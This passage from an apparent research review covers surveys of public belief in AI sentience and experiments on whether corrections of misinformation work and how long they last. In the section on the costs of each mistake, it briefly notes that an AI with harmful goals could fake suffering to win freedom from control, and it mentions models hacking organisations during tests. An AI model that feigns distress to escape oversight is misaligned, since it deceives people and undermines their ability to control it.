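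About six months earlier, in November and December 2021, the first wave of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* had questioned 1,232 US adults (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022). Of these, 18 per cent thought that sentient AI already existed, according to *Data publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence*. In 2023 the figure was about one in five. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that it was 17 per cent in late 2024, when 45 per cent said no and 38 per cent were unsure. Each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so these results show no clear change. The Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, carried out another wave in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no results from it.

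The share of Americans who believed in sentient AI hardly changed while Lemoine made his claim, Google denied it and ChatGPT came into wide use, although opposite changes in different people could have cancelled each other out. Some related attitudes did change between 2021 and 2023. According to the Sentience Institute, nine of the survey's 93 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, and people saw more mind in existing AI systems and felt more threatened by them.

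The philosopher Henry Shevlin, writing for Closer To Truth, calls the Lemoine affair perhaps the first "warning shot" and says a growing number of users attribute consciousness to AI. This could be true even though the survey results are flat. Many more people use chatbots than in 2021, so the number who think their own chatbot is conscious could have grown without much change in the share of all adults who think some AI is sentient. Belief may also have risen since 2024.

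### Why the surveys seem to disagree

Other surveys appear to show far more belief in AI sentience, or far less. In a 2024 study, Colombatto and Fleming asked Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 0 to 100, and two thirds chose a number above zero. In the University of Waterloo's *AI conscious most people say yes*, Colombatto says that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality". But the median answer, as Caviola points out, was only 16, which is hard to call a belief that ChatGPT is conscious.

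In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults to estimate the probability that any AI system had subjective experience in May 2024. The median answer was 5 per cent.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do sentient AI systems already exist? (AIMS, 2024) | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
| How capable is ChatGPT of conscious experience, from 0 to 100? (Colombatto and Fleming) | Two thirds above 0, median 16 |
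| How likely is it that an AI system has subjective experience now? (Dreksler and colleagues) | Median 5%, mean 16% |

One person could easily give answers that fit all of these results. Suppose someone thinks ChatGPT probably has no experiences but doesn't want to rule it out. They might choose 10 on Colombatto and Fleming's scale and so be counted among the two thirds. They might say 5 per cent when asked for a probability, and would probably say "no" or "not sure" when asked whether sentient AI exists.

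In the last row, the mean is three times the median because most people gave very low probabilities but a minority gave high ones. That minority could be roughly the same people who answer "yes" in the AIMS survey, although nobody has asked the same sample both questions.

The survey questions also differ in wording. Dreksler and colleagues define subjective experience to include seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain, so a system could in principle have it without being sentient. A question about whether any sentient AI exists covers systems that respondents have never used, including secret ones.

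Wording matters at least as much for questions about the future. In the first AIMS wave, people were divided between "yes", "no" and "not sure" when asked whether AI could ever be sentient. Yet the same sample put the chance of sentient AI within 100 years at 60 per cent on average, and most of those who named a date expected it within 20 years. Asking for a number seems to make people sound more confident that AI will become sentient.

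The source of the sample can change the answer too. In 2024 Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to a second group of 1,510 Americans, recruited through Prolific, a website that many psychologists use to find participants. In this group, 11 per cent thought that sentient AI existed and 64 per cent said it did not, compared with 17 per cent and 45 per cent of the nationally representative sample. About 64 per cent of the Prolific group had had a conversation with an AI or robot, compared with 29 per cent of the national sample. But measured differences in experience and demographics explained little of the gap in attitudes, so researchers can't remove the gap simply by adjusting for them.

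This makes it easy to see an effect where there is none. If a company announced that its AI might be sentient, and a journalist compared the 17 per cent from 2024 with a new poll in which two thirds gave the system some chance of experience, the announcement would seem to have changed the minds of half the country.

### Do researchers know better?

Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. The table gives the median answers.

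| Forecast, May 2024 | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI has subjective experience now | 1% | 5% |
| AI will have it by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| AI will have it by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| AI will never have it | 10% | 25% |

The researchers were more sceptical than the public that the AI systems of 2024 had experiences, but less likely to think that AI never would. So if people moved towards the researchers' views, they would become slightly more doubtful about existing systems and more open to the possibility that later ones will have experiences. An announcement that "experts say AI is not conscious" would leave out the researchers' views on future AI.

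The two groups differed more over what an AI's abilities would prove. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. None of the abilities on the list got that answer from a majority of the researchers. Someone who holds the public's view and then meets an AI that is good at therapy could conclude either that the AI has feelings or that therapists don't need them. An expert's explanation might influence which conclusion they choose, but the survey didn't test this.

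It is also unclear who counts as an expert. People who build AI systems don't necessarily know much about consciousness, and researchers who study consciousness have competing theories of it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Their median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that computers could in principle have subjective experience and a 20 per cent chance that such a system would exist by 2030. People who think computers could never be conscious seem less likely to specialise in digital minds, so this group may lean towards believing they could be.

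Tom McClelland, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, argues that agnosticism is the only "justifiable stance" because a valid test for artificial consciousness is unlikely in the foreseeable future, according to the university. If he is right, the public has a range of expert opinions but no expert finding to follow.

### An AI that experts call sentient

Ladak and Caviola tested how people respond when experts agree that an AI has feelings. According to Caviola, participants imagined a one-hour video call in the year 2200 with a new colleague called Emma, who seemed warm, friendly and completely human. They then learned that Emma was an AI designed to reproduce human psychology, and that experts unanimously agreed it had real feelings. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, the extent to which Emma, ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human had feelings and other mental states.

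About 70 per cent of participants rated the ant above Emma. Emma's ratings rose only slightly in versions of the story where participants imagined knowing Emma for a year, where Emma had a lifelike robotic body, or where Emma was an exact digital copy of a human brain. Even then, Emma rated no higher than the ant. Many participants gave the reason that Emma wasn't biological.

The experts' agreement had a small effect, though Caviola's summary is inconsistent about its direction. It reports slightly higher ratings from people who heard about the experts, but gives their average as 8.60 and the average for people who heard nothing about experts as 13.83. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which appears to report the same experiments, confirms in its abstract that expert endorsement raised the ratings. Caviola's summary most likely has the two averages swapped, in which case unanimous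 expert opinion added about five points out of 100.

This is a small effect for the strongest expert endorsement anyone could hope for. But it doesn't follow that people ignored the experts. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an AI like Emma could feel anything, and that unanimous agreement among experts is ten times likelier if it can than if it can't. Bayes' rule raises their estimate only to about 9 per cent:

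(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99) ≈ 0.09

The calculation is only a loose guide, because participants were asked how much feeling Emma had, not how likely it was that Emma had any. Still, people who are almost certain that silicon can't feel need very strong evidence to change their minds, and may reasonably wonder how the experts could know.

The averages also don't show how widely participants disagreed. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, many gave the most advanced systems very low ratings, while others gave very high ones. The largest increase came from a story in which the AI had gradually developed from a human and kept that person's memories. Imagining a call in 2200 is a poor substitute for meeting such a system, and Caviola expects that attitudes could change quickly once people meet one.

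### Pleading, videos and descriptions

Allen and Caviola tested the effect of a real conversation. Caviola reports that they instructed GPT-4 to act as if it were sentient and had people play a game with it for money. In each of three rounds, participants could earn more by "harming" the AI. If they did, it described its suffering at length and begged them to stop. If they didn't, it expressed gratitude or relief. On a scale where 100 meant as much capacity to suffer as a human, the AI's average rating rose from 9.5 before the game to 15.1 afterwards. Most participants seem to have regarded the pleading as an act.

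They were still somewhat reluctant to harm it. On average they harmed it in 1.8 of the three rounds and gave up money in the others. Many of those who held back said that harming it was "just wrong" or would reflect badly on their character. So how people treat an AI is a poor guide to what they believe about it. A company that saw customers being polite to its chatbot might wrongly conclude that they thought it had feelings, and telling them it wasn't sentient might not make them any ruder.

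A short video can change beliefs by a similarly modest amount. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three, each under five minutes long. One video explained that language models work by predicting the next word, another showed how to use them as tools, and the third presented them as companions that might connect with people. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

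People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings for emotional capacities (an average of 2.15, against 1.62 in the other groups) and for cognitive ones such as remembering (5.00 against 4.47). The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had touched on. It appeared again nine months later in a new experiment with 604 people.

The videos about machines and tools did not change these beliefs. Ratings for emotional capacities were already close to the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to fall, but ratings for cognitive capacities had plenty of room and didn't fall either. Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings. A company that tries to correct a belief in AI sentience by explaining how its models work could therefore leave people with the same opinion and make them surer of it.

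Using a language model may change people's beliefs more than an explanation does. In the later experiment, some of the people who had watched the companion video then answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta, whose answers were often wrong or inconsistent. They rated the cognitive capacities of language models lower than people who had watched the same video but hadn't yet used Theta (5.41 against 5.83). Ratings of emotional capacities showed no such change across the experiment as a whole.

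A message also doesn't have to be about sentience to affect what people believe about it. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 participants in total. Each participant read about an AI described as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient, both, or neither. Describing the AI as sentient did more to increase how much mind people saw in it and their moral concern for AI in general, while describing it as autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening.

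People who read that the AI was sentient also thought it was more autonomous, and people who read that it was autonomous thought it was more sentient, though this second effect was smaller. A company that advertises an "autonomous agent" could therefore slightly increase belief in AI sentience even while it officially says its systems feel nothing.

These experiments all tested an initial message and measured its effect almost immediately. None later retracted the message, so applying the research on continued influence to AI sentience requires guesswork.

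### What companies, the Pope and legislators have said

The authorities disagree, partly because they are answering different questions. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. In October 2026 it announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts research, dark themes in fiction and ordinary frustration. It is a precaution, and Anthropic would not have to retract it if its models turned out to feel nothing.

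Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. Dreksler and colleagues quote his 2025 description of AI welfare research as "premature, and frankly dangerous". More recently, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings...* (2026), he has argued that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. That danger would be just as real if the models were sentient, so someone could reject his view of consciousness and still share his worry.

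On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations...*, 2026). His point is mainly about who should answer for what AI does. A person could agree with him about personhood and still want some protection for an AI that might suffer, just as many countries punish cruelty to animals without treating animals as legal persons.

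A 2024 Utah law bars public bodies from granting legal personhood to AI, which is a decision about the law rather than a claim that could be false. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 went further and declared AI systems "nonsentient", which is a factual claim. Passing the bill would not make that claim true, and a later legislature would have to repeal the declaration if the evidence changed.

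Only the Ohio bill and Suleyman's denial make a claim about sentience that could be wrong. They are also much broader than Google's 2022 denial, which covered only LaMDA. Google may well have been right, and a later sentient system would not change that. A denial that covers all AI becomes more likely to be wrong as new kinds of systems are built.

Listeners also have reason to discount what companies say, whether they deny sentience or claim it. Admitting sentience would be expensive, but McClelland warns that the industry could also exploit the lack of evidence by presenting consciousness as the "next level of AI cleverness". A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is usually better evidence than one that serves them, but it is hard to tell which kind a company is making about sentience.

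### The cost of each mistake

A confident correction could itself be wrong and need correcting later. If officials announced that AI was not sentient in order to calm people like Lemoine, and they were wrong, the announcement would help to justify mistreating beings that can suffer. The opposite error might lead people to make large sacrifices for machines that feel nothing.

Caviola describes several risks if a society wrongly believes that AI is sentient. It could spend money and effort on the welfare of machines instead of people or animals. It might also restrict useful systems, for example in medicine. People might oppose safety measures because training an AI to share human values looks like brainwashing, or they might grant freedom to dangerous systems. An AI with harmful goals could pretend to suffer to win that freedom. At a personal level, McClelland says that an emotional bond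 with an AI could be "existentially toxic" if it depends on a false belief that the AI is conscious.

The main harm from wrongly denying that AI systems are sentient is suffering, perhaps on an enormous scale. Companies can copy software cheaply, so there could be billions or trillions of sentient systems working without rest and unable to refuse. Developers might also train them not to express distress, which would remove one of the few signs that anything was wrong.

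Very different probabilities can justify precautions, depending on how these costs compare. Let p be the chance that a system is sentient, U the cost of ignoring its sentience if it is, and O the cost of protecting it if it isn't. Protection is worthwhile when p × U is greater than (1 − p) × O, which means when

p > O / (O + U)

If the probability that a system is sentient is 5 per cent, the public's median estimate for 2024, protecting it makes sense only if ignoring a sentient system is at least 19 times as bad as protecting one that feels nothing. That is easy to believe for a ban on extreme abuse, which would burden people very little, but much harder to believe for a right to refuse work or to avoid being switched off.

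Most people seem to want more certainty than this. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents how confident they would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. The median answer was 67 per cent among the public and 65 per cent among AI researchers. Taken literally, a threshold of about two thirds implies that protecting an AI that isn't sentient is twice as bad as ignoring one that is. Few respondents can have meant that. They were probably thinking about how sure one should be before accepting a surprising claim, not how bad it would be to be wrong.

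Society could also make both mistakes at once. Caviola expects people to worry most about AI companions, which talk about their feelings, and to overlook systems that work in the background. If sentience depends on how a system processes information and not on how it talks, people might protect companions that feel nothing while ignoring background systems that suffer. People already treat pets and farm animals very differently. *What will society think about AI consciousness?* (Caviola, Sebo and Birch, 2025) uses attitudes to animals as a guide to how psychological, social and economic pressures could shape beliefs about AI. Biologists can at least compare animals' brains and behaviour with our own, but an AI's pleas or denials do little to help an official decide which mistake to risk.

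## Which corrections work, and how long do they last?

In most experiments, a plain statement that the claim was wrong produces most of the correction's effect. Some additions help a little, but the effect of almost any correction fades, often within weeks. Most of this evidence comes from experiments on invented news, politics and health. The main exception is an experiment on AI's environmental impact, but it tested messages rather than corrections.

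### Saying what really happened

A correction usually weakens a false claim's influence if it replaces the cause it withdraws with another, such as arson in the warehouse story. The older experiments on gaps in people's understanding of an event found this effect.

*Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022), a review of that research, reports that naming another cause worked best alongside a warning that some of the information might be wrong, but even then the false claim kept some influence. In some experiments, naming another cause made no difference. Outside the laboratory, officials who retract a false explanation often don't yet know the true one.

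Offering another cause suits claims about AI incidents. If investigators found that AI had played no part in the cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, explaining how the attackers got in would probably work better than only ruling out AI. Forecasts and claims about sentience don't usually explain an event, so there is no other cause to offer.

### Repeating the claim in order to deny it

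For years, many communication experts worried that repeating a false claim, even to deny it, would make it more familiar and therefore more believable. The *Debunking Handbook*, a guide by psychologists, warned of this in 2011 but largely dropped the warning in its 2020 edition.

Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tested the effect of repeating misinformation when correcting it, while tracking readers' eye movements. Seventy-four students at an Australian university read 12 pairs of short news reports. The first report in each pair gave a cause for an event, such as arson for a bushfire. The second report either did not correct that cause, blamed lightning without mentioning arson, or said that the authorities had ruled out arson and then blamed lightning. The researchers scored from 0 to 1 how much the students' later inferences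 relied on the first cause.

| Second report | Reliance on the first cause | Named the first cause when asked what happened | Recalled that the explanation had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the first cause alone | 0.70 | 73% | – |
| Gave a new cause only | 0.55 | 53% | 32% |
| Restated and denied the first cause, then gave a new one | 0.49 | 65% | 53% |

People who read the restated claim remembered it better but relied on it less, contrary to the old worry that repeating a claim would make people rely on it more. Repetition seems to have helped them remember that the authorities had rejected the first cause.

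The eye movements fit this explanation. Participants spent longer on reports that changed the cause, even after the researchers adjusted for text length. They read slightly faster when the report restated the claim (219 words a minute against 210). Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the reminder made it easier to connect the new information with the old. Stronger readers benefited more from the corrections. This is a problem for public bodies because many of the people they need to reach read less well than university students.

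The gain from restating the claim was small and may not have come from the repetition itself. Only the restated version included an explicit statement that the authorities had ruled out the first cause. Readers of the other version had to infer this from the mention of lightning, so some of the benefit may have come from the clear denial. Participants answered the questions in the same session, so the experiment didn't test whether the gain lasted.

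In either case, an institution has little reason to avoid naming the claim it is correcting. But a headline that repeats the claim and leaves the denial to the article, as TweakTown's did with the drone story, can mislead the many people who read only the headline.

### Explaining how the mistake happened

People might find a correction more convincing if they know how the error arose. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) tested this with 365 Americans, who read the warehouse story as a series of tweets. Each person saw no correction, a plain correction, a correction explaining that the false claim was an honest mistake, or one explaining that it was a lie.

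People who saw no correction mentioned the paint and gas about three times as often as people who saw any of the corrections. Neither correction with an explanation worked detectably better than the plain one, though the researchers couldn't rule out a modest benefit. They suggest that a story about a lie may make people surer that the claim was false but also more suspicious of whoever is correcting it.

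A second experiment, with 158 people, produced the same result for the fire and for a new story in which early reports blamed a drunk driver for a van crash. The choice of story mattered much more than the explanation. Among people who read the plain correction, 22 per cent remembered it but still blamed drink for the crash at least once, while 65 per cent made the equivalent mistake about the fire.

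That 65 per cent is also far above the 27 per cent in the first experiment, possibly because the researchers had added a message listing common causes of industrial fires to give people alternatives to consider. The list included flammable substances, which may have given people a new reason to suspect the paint. This is only a guess, because each group had about 20 people.

In Bayesian terms, explaining an error should help because it removes the reason for believing the original report. It may add little, though, if readers of a plain correction already assume that someone made a mistake. An explanation can still help readers check the correction. Hao's explanation that a document had confused litres with cubic metres, for example, let readers check her new figure themselves.

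### Warning people in advance

Inoculation, or prebunking, means warning people about a false claim or a misleading technique and refuting it before they encounter it. In Buczel and colleagues' experiment with 137 people in Poland, about half were inoculated. They read a warning about misinformation, then a story about a supposedly harmful food additive that turned out to be safe. They learned how much the story had misled them and read about how misinformation works. Everyone then read six short news stories, some of which included a claim and its retraction.

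Inoculation worked best when the retraction came from someone both informed and independent, such as the director of an anti-doping committee in a story about a footballer accused of doping. After such retractions, the researchers did not detect that inoculated people relied on the claim any more than they relied on the same idea when a story never mentioned it. Inoculation had no detectable benefit when the person retracting the claim had inside knowledge but a reason to lie, such as the footballer's manager.

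Inoculated people were also less likely to suggest the false cause in stories that had never mentioned it. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from general caution, which could make people doubt true statements too.

A much larger experiment, in October 2022, compared warnings with rebuttals among 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Participants read a misleading article about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. Some read a warning about common misleading techniques beforehand, and others read a rebuttal afterwards. Both reduced agreement with the article's main claim, typically by a few percentage points.

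The rebuttals did slightly better than the warnings, probably because they dealt with the specific claim. About 32 per cent of people who read a warning thought it was trying to manipulate them, compared with 26 per cent of those who read a rebuttal. The researchers measured these effects immediately, so they could have missed a longer-term advantage for warnings.

Carey, Fogarty and colleagues found some evidence that prebunking has advantages over corrections when they tested messages about election fraud in the United States and Brazil. Their prebunking messages warned of false claims about future elections and explained how officials keep elections secure. In the United States, the effects of these messages lasted somewhat longer than those of corrections from credible sources. In Brazil, prebunking had more consistent immediate effects than the corrections.

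Prebunking is possible only when someone can predict the false claim. For AI, an obvious candidate is a report of a dramatic event that happened only in a simulation or not at all. An official could warn people to check whether an AI "attack" really happened or was part of a test. That advice would have helped with the drone story in 2023. In 2026, though, it could have led people to dismiss true reports that models had hacked into real organisations during tests.

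### Reporting what experts agree on

Officials can also correct a belief by telling people that experts agree it is wrong. In 2022 van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled experiments on this approach, mainly about climate change and genetically modified food. A single message had a moderate effect on people's estimates of how much scientists agree (a standardised difference of 0.55) and a much smaller effect on whether people believed the facts themselves (0.12).

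People can learn what scientists think without fully adopting the same view. In Ladak and Caviola's experiment on a fictional AI called Emma, unanimous expert opinion that Emma had feelings raised people's ratings only slightly. Combining techniques may help. Buczel and colleagues describe a climate experiment in which inoculation protected people from misinformation better than a statement of the scientific consensus did alone.

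The greater difficulty with AI is finding a consensus to report. Researchers disagree about whether AI could escape human control and about what would make a system sentient, so an official who said that "experts agree" on either question would be wrong.

Experts do agree on some narrower questions. Officials could reasonably have cited the cryptographers who dismissed Anthropic's theoretical attack on the newer encryption as impractical. But officials would have needed to specify which attack they meant, so that people didn't confuse it with the unrelated weaknesses the companies disclosed days later.

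### Who should make the correction?

In experiments Guillory and Geraci published in 2013, people read that a politician had taken a bribe and then read a denial. They relied on the accusation less when the denial came from someone trustworthy, but the speaker's expertise, meaning access to the truth, made no difference. This implies that an honest outsider could correct a claim better than a well-informed insider.

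Susmann and Wegener (2022), in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, point out a flaw in this comparison. Two of the three expert sources were the politician himself and his campaign manager. They were well placed to know about a bribe but had an obvious interest in denying it.

To separate the two, Susmann and Wegener gave 226 people a version of the warehouse story in which a police investigator retracts the claim about paint and gas. Participants read that he had either more than 20 years' experience or less than one. Some also learned that he owned shares in the paper company, and that the shares would lose value if he found it had stored the materials carelessly. Greater experience made the retraction more believable, and reduced belief in the claim, only when he had no shares. A second experiment with 353 people had similar results.

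Even highly credible corrections don't eliminate a claim's influence. Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, re-examined whether a source's trustworthiness matters more than its expertise and found mixed evidence. According to Buczel and colleagues, retractions from trustworthy sources did not reduce reliance on the claim in the second experiment. People who believed a retraction generally relied on the claim less, but Ecker and Antonio found that the claim still had substantial influence after retractions that participants had rated as highly credible.

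A public body's credibility can also make its own mistakes harder to correct. Hey and colleagues describe two of their earlier experiments in which a credible source made the original claim harder to undo, while a credible corrector made the correction more effective. The two effects were about the same size. An agency that corrects its own mistake may therefore face both effects, although in those experiments the claim and the correction came from different people.

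The four-country experiment attributed some of its warnings and rebuttals to a real official source, the European Commission, and gave no source for the others. On average, the Commission's name made no difference. But among people with little trust in the European Union, a rebuttal reduced the article's credibility less when it carried the Commission's name. This result is tentative because the researchers measured trust only after people had read the messages. These findings give the Commission little reason to hide its name, but some reason to look for other messengers to reach people who distrust it.

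The messenger's identity also hardly mattered in an experiment about AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans a message about AI's environmental benefits, a message about its environmental harms, or no message. Each message came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

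| Message | Change from a scientist | Change from a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI's environmental benefits | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI's environmental costs | −28.4 | −30.4 |

People who saw no message gave an average rating of 8.5, so one short text could move the average to either side of neutral. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, which may be why the messengers had such similar effects. Neither was a company with something to sell or a politician from a particular party. Brodeur and colleagues didn't correct anything, so their results show that opinions about AI's environmental impact are easy to move at first, but don't show how easily a correction could move them back.

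If the results on vested interest apply to AI, a company that reassures people about its own models is like the investigator with shares. An independent institute with access to the models would be more credible, provided people knew it was independent. In Hey and colleagues' experiment about the dead fish, credibility mattered only when people learned about a source before reading its statement, so the institute should say who it is before making its statement.

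### Conversations with AI models

AI models can also deliver corrections. In 2024 Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A language model then argued against those reasons in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was still present two months later, which is much longer than most corrections last.

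The evidence in these conversations seems to matter more than whether an AI delivers it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in which the effect disappeared when researchers told the model to persuade people without giving counterevidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations reduced belief by similar amounts whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. The main advantage of a conversation may be that it can respond to each person's own reasons for a belief, which an ordinary fact-check can't do.

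Rani and colleagues tested whether people also learned to judge claims without help. Over a month, 67 participants looked at news headlines with pictures, some real and some made by AI. They discussed each item with a model that could search the web, then judged new items alone. Accuracy was 21 per cent higher with the model's help. But when people judged new items alone, they did 15.3 per cent worse in the fourth week than at the start.

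The paper's warning that AI may erode people's skills goes further than this evidence. People's unassisted accuracy, measured before each session's conversations, didn't change significantly over the month. The decline appeared only in tests taken right after people had used the model, when they may have been tired or less willing to make an effort. The sample was small, and each test had only a few items. The experiment suggests that correcting someone's beliefs with AI doesn't teach them to spot the next false claim, but it doesn't contradict Costello and colleagues' finding that a corrected belief can stay corrected.

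These conversations can be less persuasive when people suspect the chatbot of political bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. The strongest version of this message also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

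Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, with the strongest warning. The share of people who completely changed their minds was also lower with the warning, at 22 rather than 34 per cent. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

The model remained fairly persuasive even after participants were warned that it was biased against their side. But they saw only one warning, just before one conversation. Years of hearing the same accusation from politicians they trust could have a larger effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison also note that people can use the same persuasive ability to spread falsehoods.

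### Can an AI correct beliefs about AI?

The conversations in these experiments were about conspiracy theories, news and economics. A conversation about AI would raise another problem, because the model and its maker are part of the subject.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether OpenAI's models are dangerous. OpenAI trained ChatGPT and would profit from a reassuring answer. Even if the answer is accurate, the person has a better reason to doubt it than a Republican has to doubt what ChatGPT says about rent control. Asking a rival company's model would avoid part of the problem, but all AI companies have some interest in persuading people that AI is safe enough to use.

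The model could help by giving evidence people can check elsewhere. If it says the Air Force never ran the drone simulation, it can direct them to Hamilton's retraction. But the company may hold most of the evidence about an unreleased model's safety, and then an outside evaluator would be a better source.

A model's answer about whether it is sentient might not convince people even if it is accurate, since training could lead the model to claim or deny feelings whether or not it has any. The conversation can also affect the belief it is meant to correct. In Allen and Caviola's experiment, people attributed slightly more capacity for suffering to an AI after it had pleaded with them. A warm, thoughtful denial of sentience might likewise make some people wonder whether the model is sentient. Researchers could test this by having the same model deny sentience in a friendly tone to some people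 and a mechanical tone to others.

### How quickly corrections fade

*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments on fact-checks with 6,983 participants in total. In the first, Americans read fact-checks of real claims about politicians, including Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley. Their beliefs changed immediately, but the effect had largely faded two weeks later.

The second experiment concerned claims that Donald Trump planned to cut Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, and that Kamala Harris wanted to defund the police. Participants answered again after different delays, and some received reminders to think about whether the claims were accurate, without seeing the full fact-check again. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact-check with accuracy prompts*, the fact-check's effect weakened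 after about five to seven days, but those who received reminders were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks.

In an earlier set of eight experiments, conducted with 17,629 people during the 2020 US election campaign, an estimated 48.9 per cent of a fact-check's effect remained after a week and 34.3 per cent after more than two weeks. Coppock and colleagues had originally reported 66 and 50 per cent in 2023. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, on Alexander Coppock's website, gives the lower figures and withdraws the claim that the effect was still detectable after two weeks.

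The corrected figure for two weeks has a 95 per cent confidence interval of −7 to 76 per cent, so the effect could have vanished or mostly survived. Of the six claims the researchers followed for that long, only one still showed a detectable effect, and that effect had barely faded.

*Do Corrective Effects Last?* reports that corrections about immigration had a detectable effect up to four weeks later, and that repeating them made the effect last longer. Fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States and Britain, however, lost their measurable effect within weeks. The subject and how often people hear the original claim again probably both matter, but these experiments differ in too many ways to show which matters more.

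The measured effect of a correction can fade even if the people who saw it don't return to the false belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that belief in a claim averages 60 per cent among people who saw no correction and 30 per cent among those who did. Two weeks later, the gap has shrunk to 10 points. The corrected group may have risen to 50 per cent because the correction wore off. Or the uncorrected group may have fallen to 40 per cent because people forgot the claim, in which case repeating the correction would be unnecessary.

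Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by reporting each group's beliefs as well as the gap between them. Both groups may forget an invented accident they read about once, but a correction is more likely to wear off when politicians and the media keep repeating the claim. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' month-long study of common myths, belief returned mostly among people who had forgotten what the correction said.

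An agency that corrects a claim about AI danger should plan to repeat the correction, especially when the claim is back in the news. One press release may reach people on the day it is issued but have little effect on what they believe a month later.

The table lists the longest interval after which researchers found an effect in the experiments described here.

| Technique | Effect | Longest interval with an effect | Did any of these tests concern AI? |
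|---|---|---|---|
| Naming another cause | Usually reduces reliance on the claim, but doesn't eliminate it | Same session | No |
| Restating the claim and denying it | Small gain over giving a new cause alone (reliance of 0.49 instead of 0.55) | Same session | No |
| Explaining how the error arose | No detectable gain over a plain correction | None found | No |
| Inoculation | Reduces agreement by a few percentage points | Longer than corrections from credible sources in one US comparison | No |
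| Reporting expert consensus | Small effect on belief (0.12) | Not established | Yes, the story about Emma |
| Choosing an expert without a vested interest | Makes a retraction more believable | Same session | Only a test of messages about AI's environmental impact, not corrections |
| Conversation with an AI model | About a 20 per cent fall in belief in a conspiracy theory | Two months | No, although an AI made the correction |
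| Reminders to think about accuracy | Make a fact-check's effect last longer | Up to two weeks | No |
| Repeating the correction | Makes its effect last longer | Up to four weeks | No |

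## How should a first statement be worded if it may later change?

If experiments on COVID-19 vaccines are a guide, officials should give a specific estimate with a range around it. People who knew that an estimate was uncertain usually reacted less badly when worse news arrived, and telling them about the uncertainty did little harm at the start. Because the effects of most corrections fade, it helps to have less to correct. None of these experiments concerned official statements about AI. The direct evidence on AI comes from a small study of a chatbot that gave people wrong information about spinach and sleep.

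### Announcing a vaccine, then bad news

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2020 experiment in which 328 people in the UK imagined a government representative announcing a vaccine. One group read that the vaccine was 60 per cent effective and would significantly reduce infections. The other read that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then imagined that, a week later, they found research putting its effectiveness nearer to 40 per cent.

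At first, there was no detectable difference between the two announcements in trust or in willingness to have the vaccine. After the bad news, both measures fell further among people who had read the confident version (d = 0.34 for each). That group ended up trusting the representative less than the other group did. They were also slightly less willing to have the vaccine, but that difference (d = 0.20) was not statistically significant, so the evidence is stronger for trust than for willingness.

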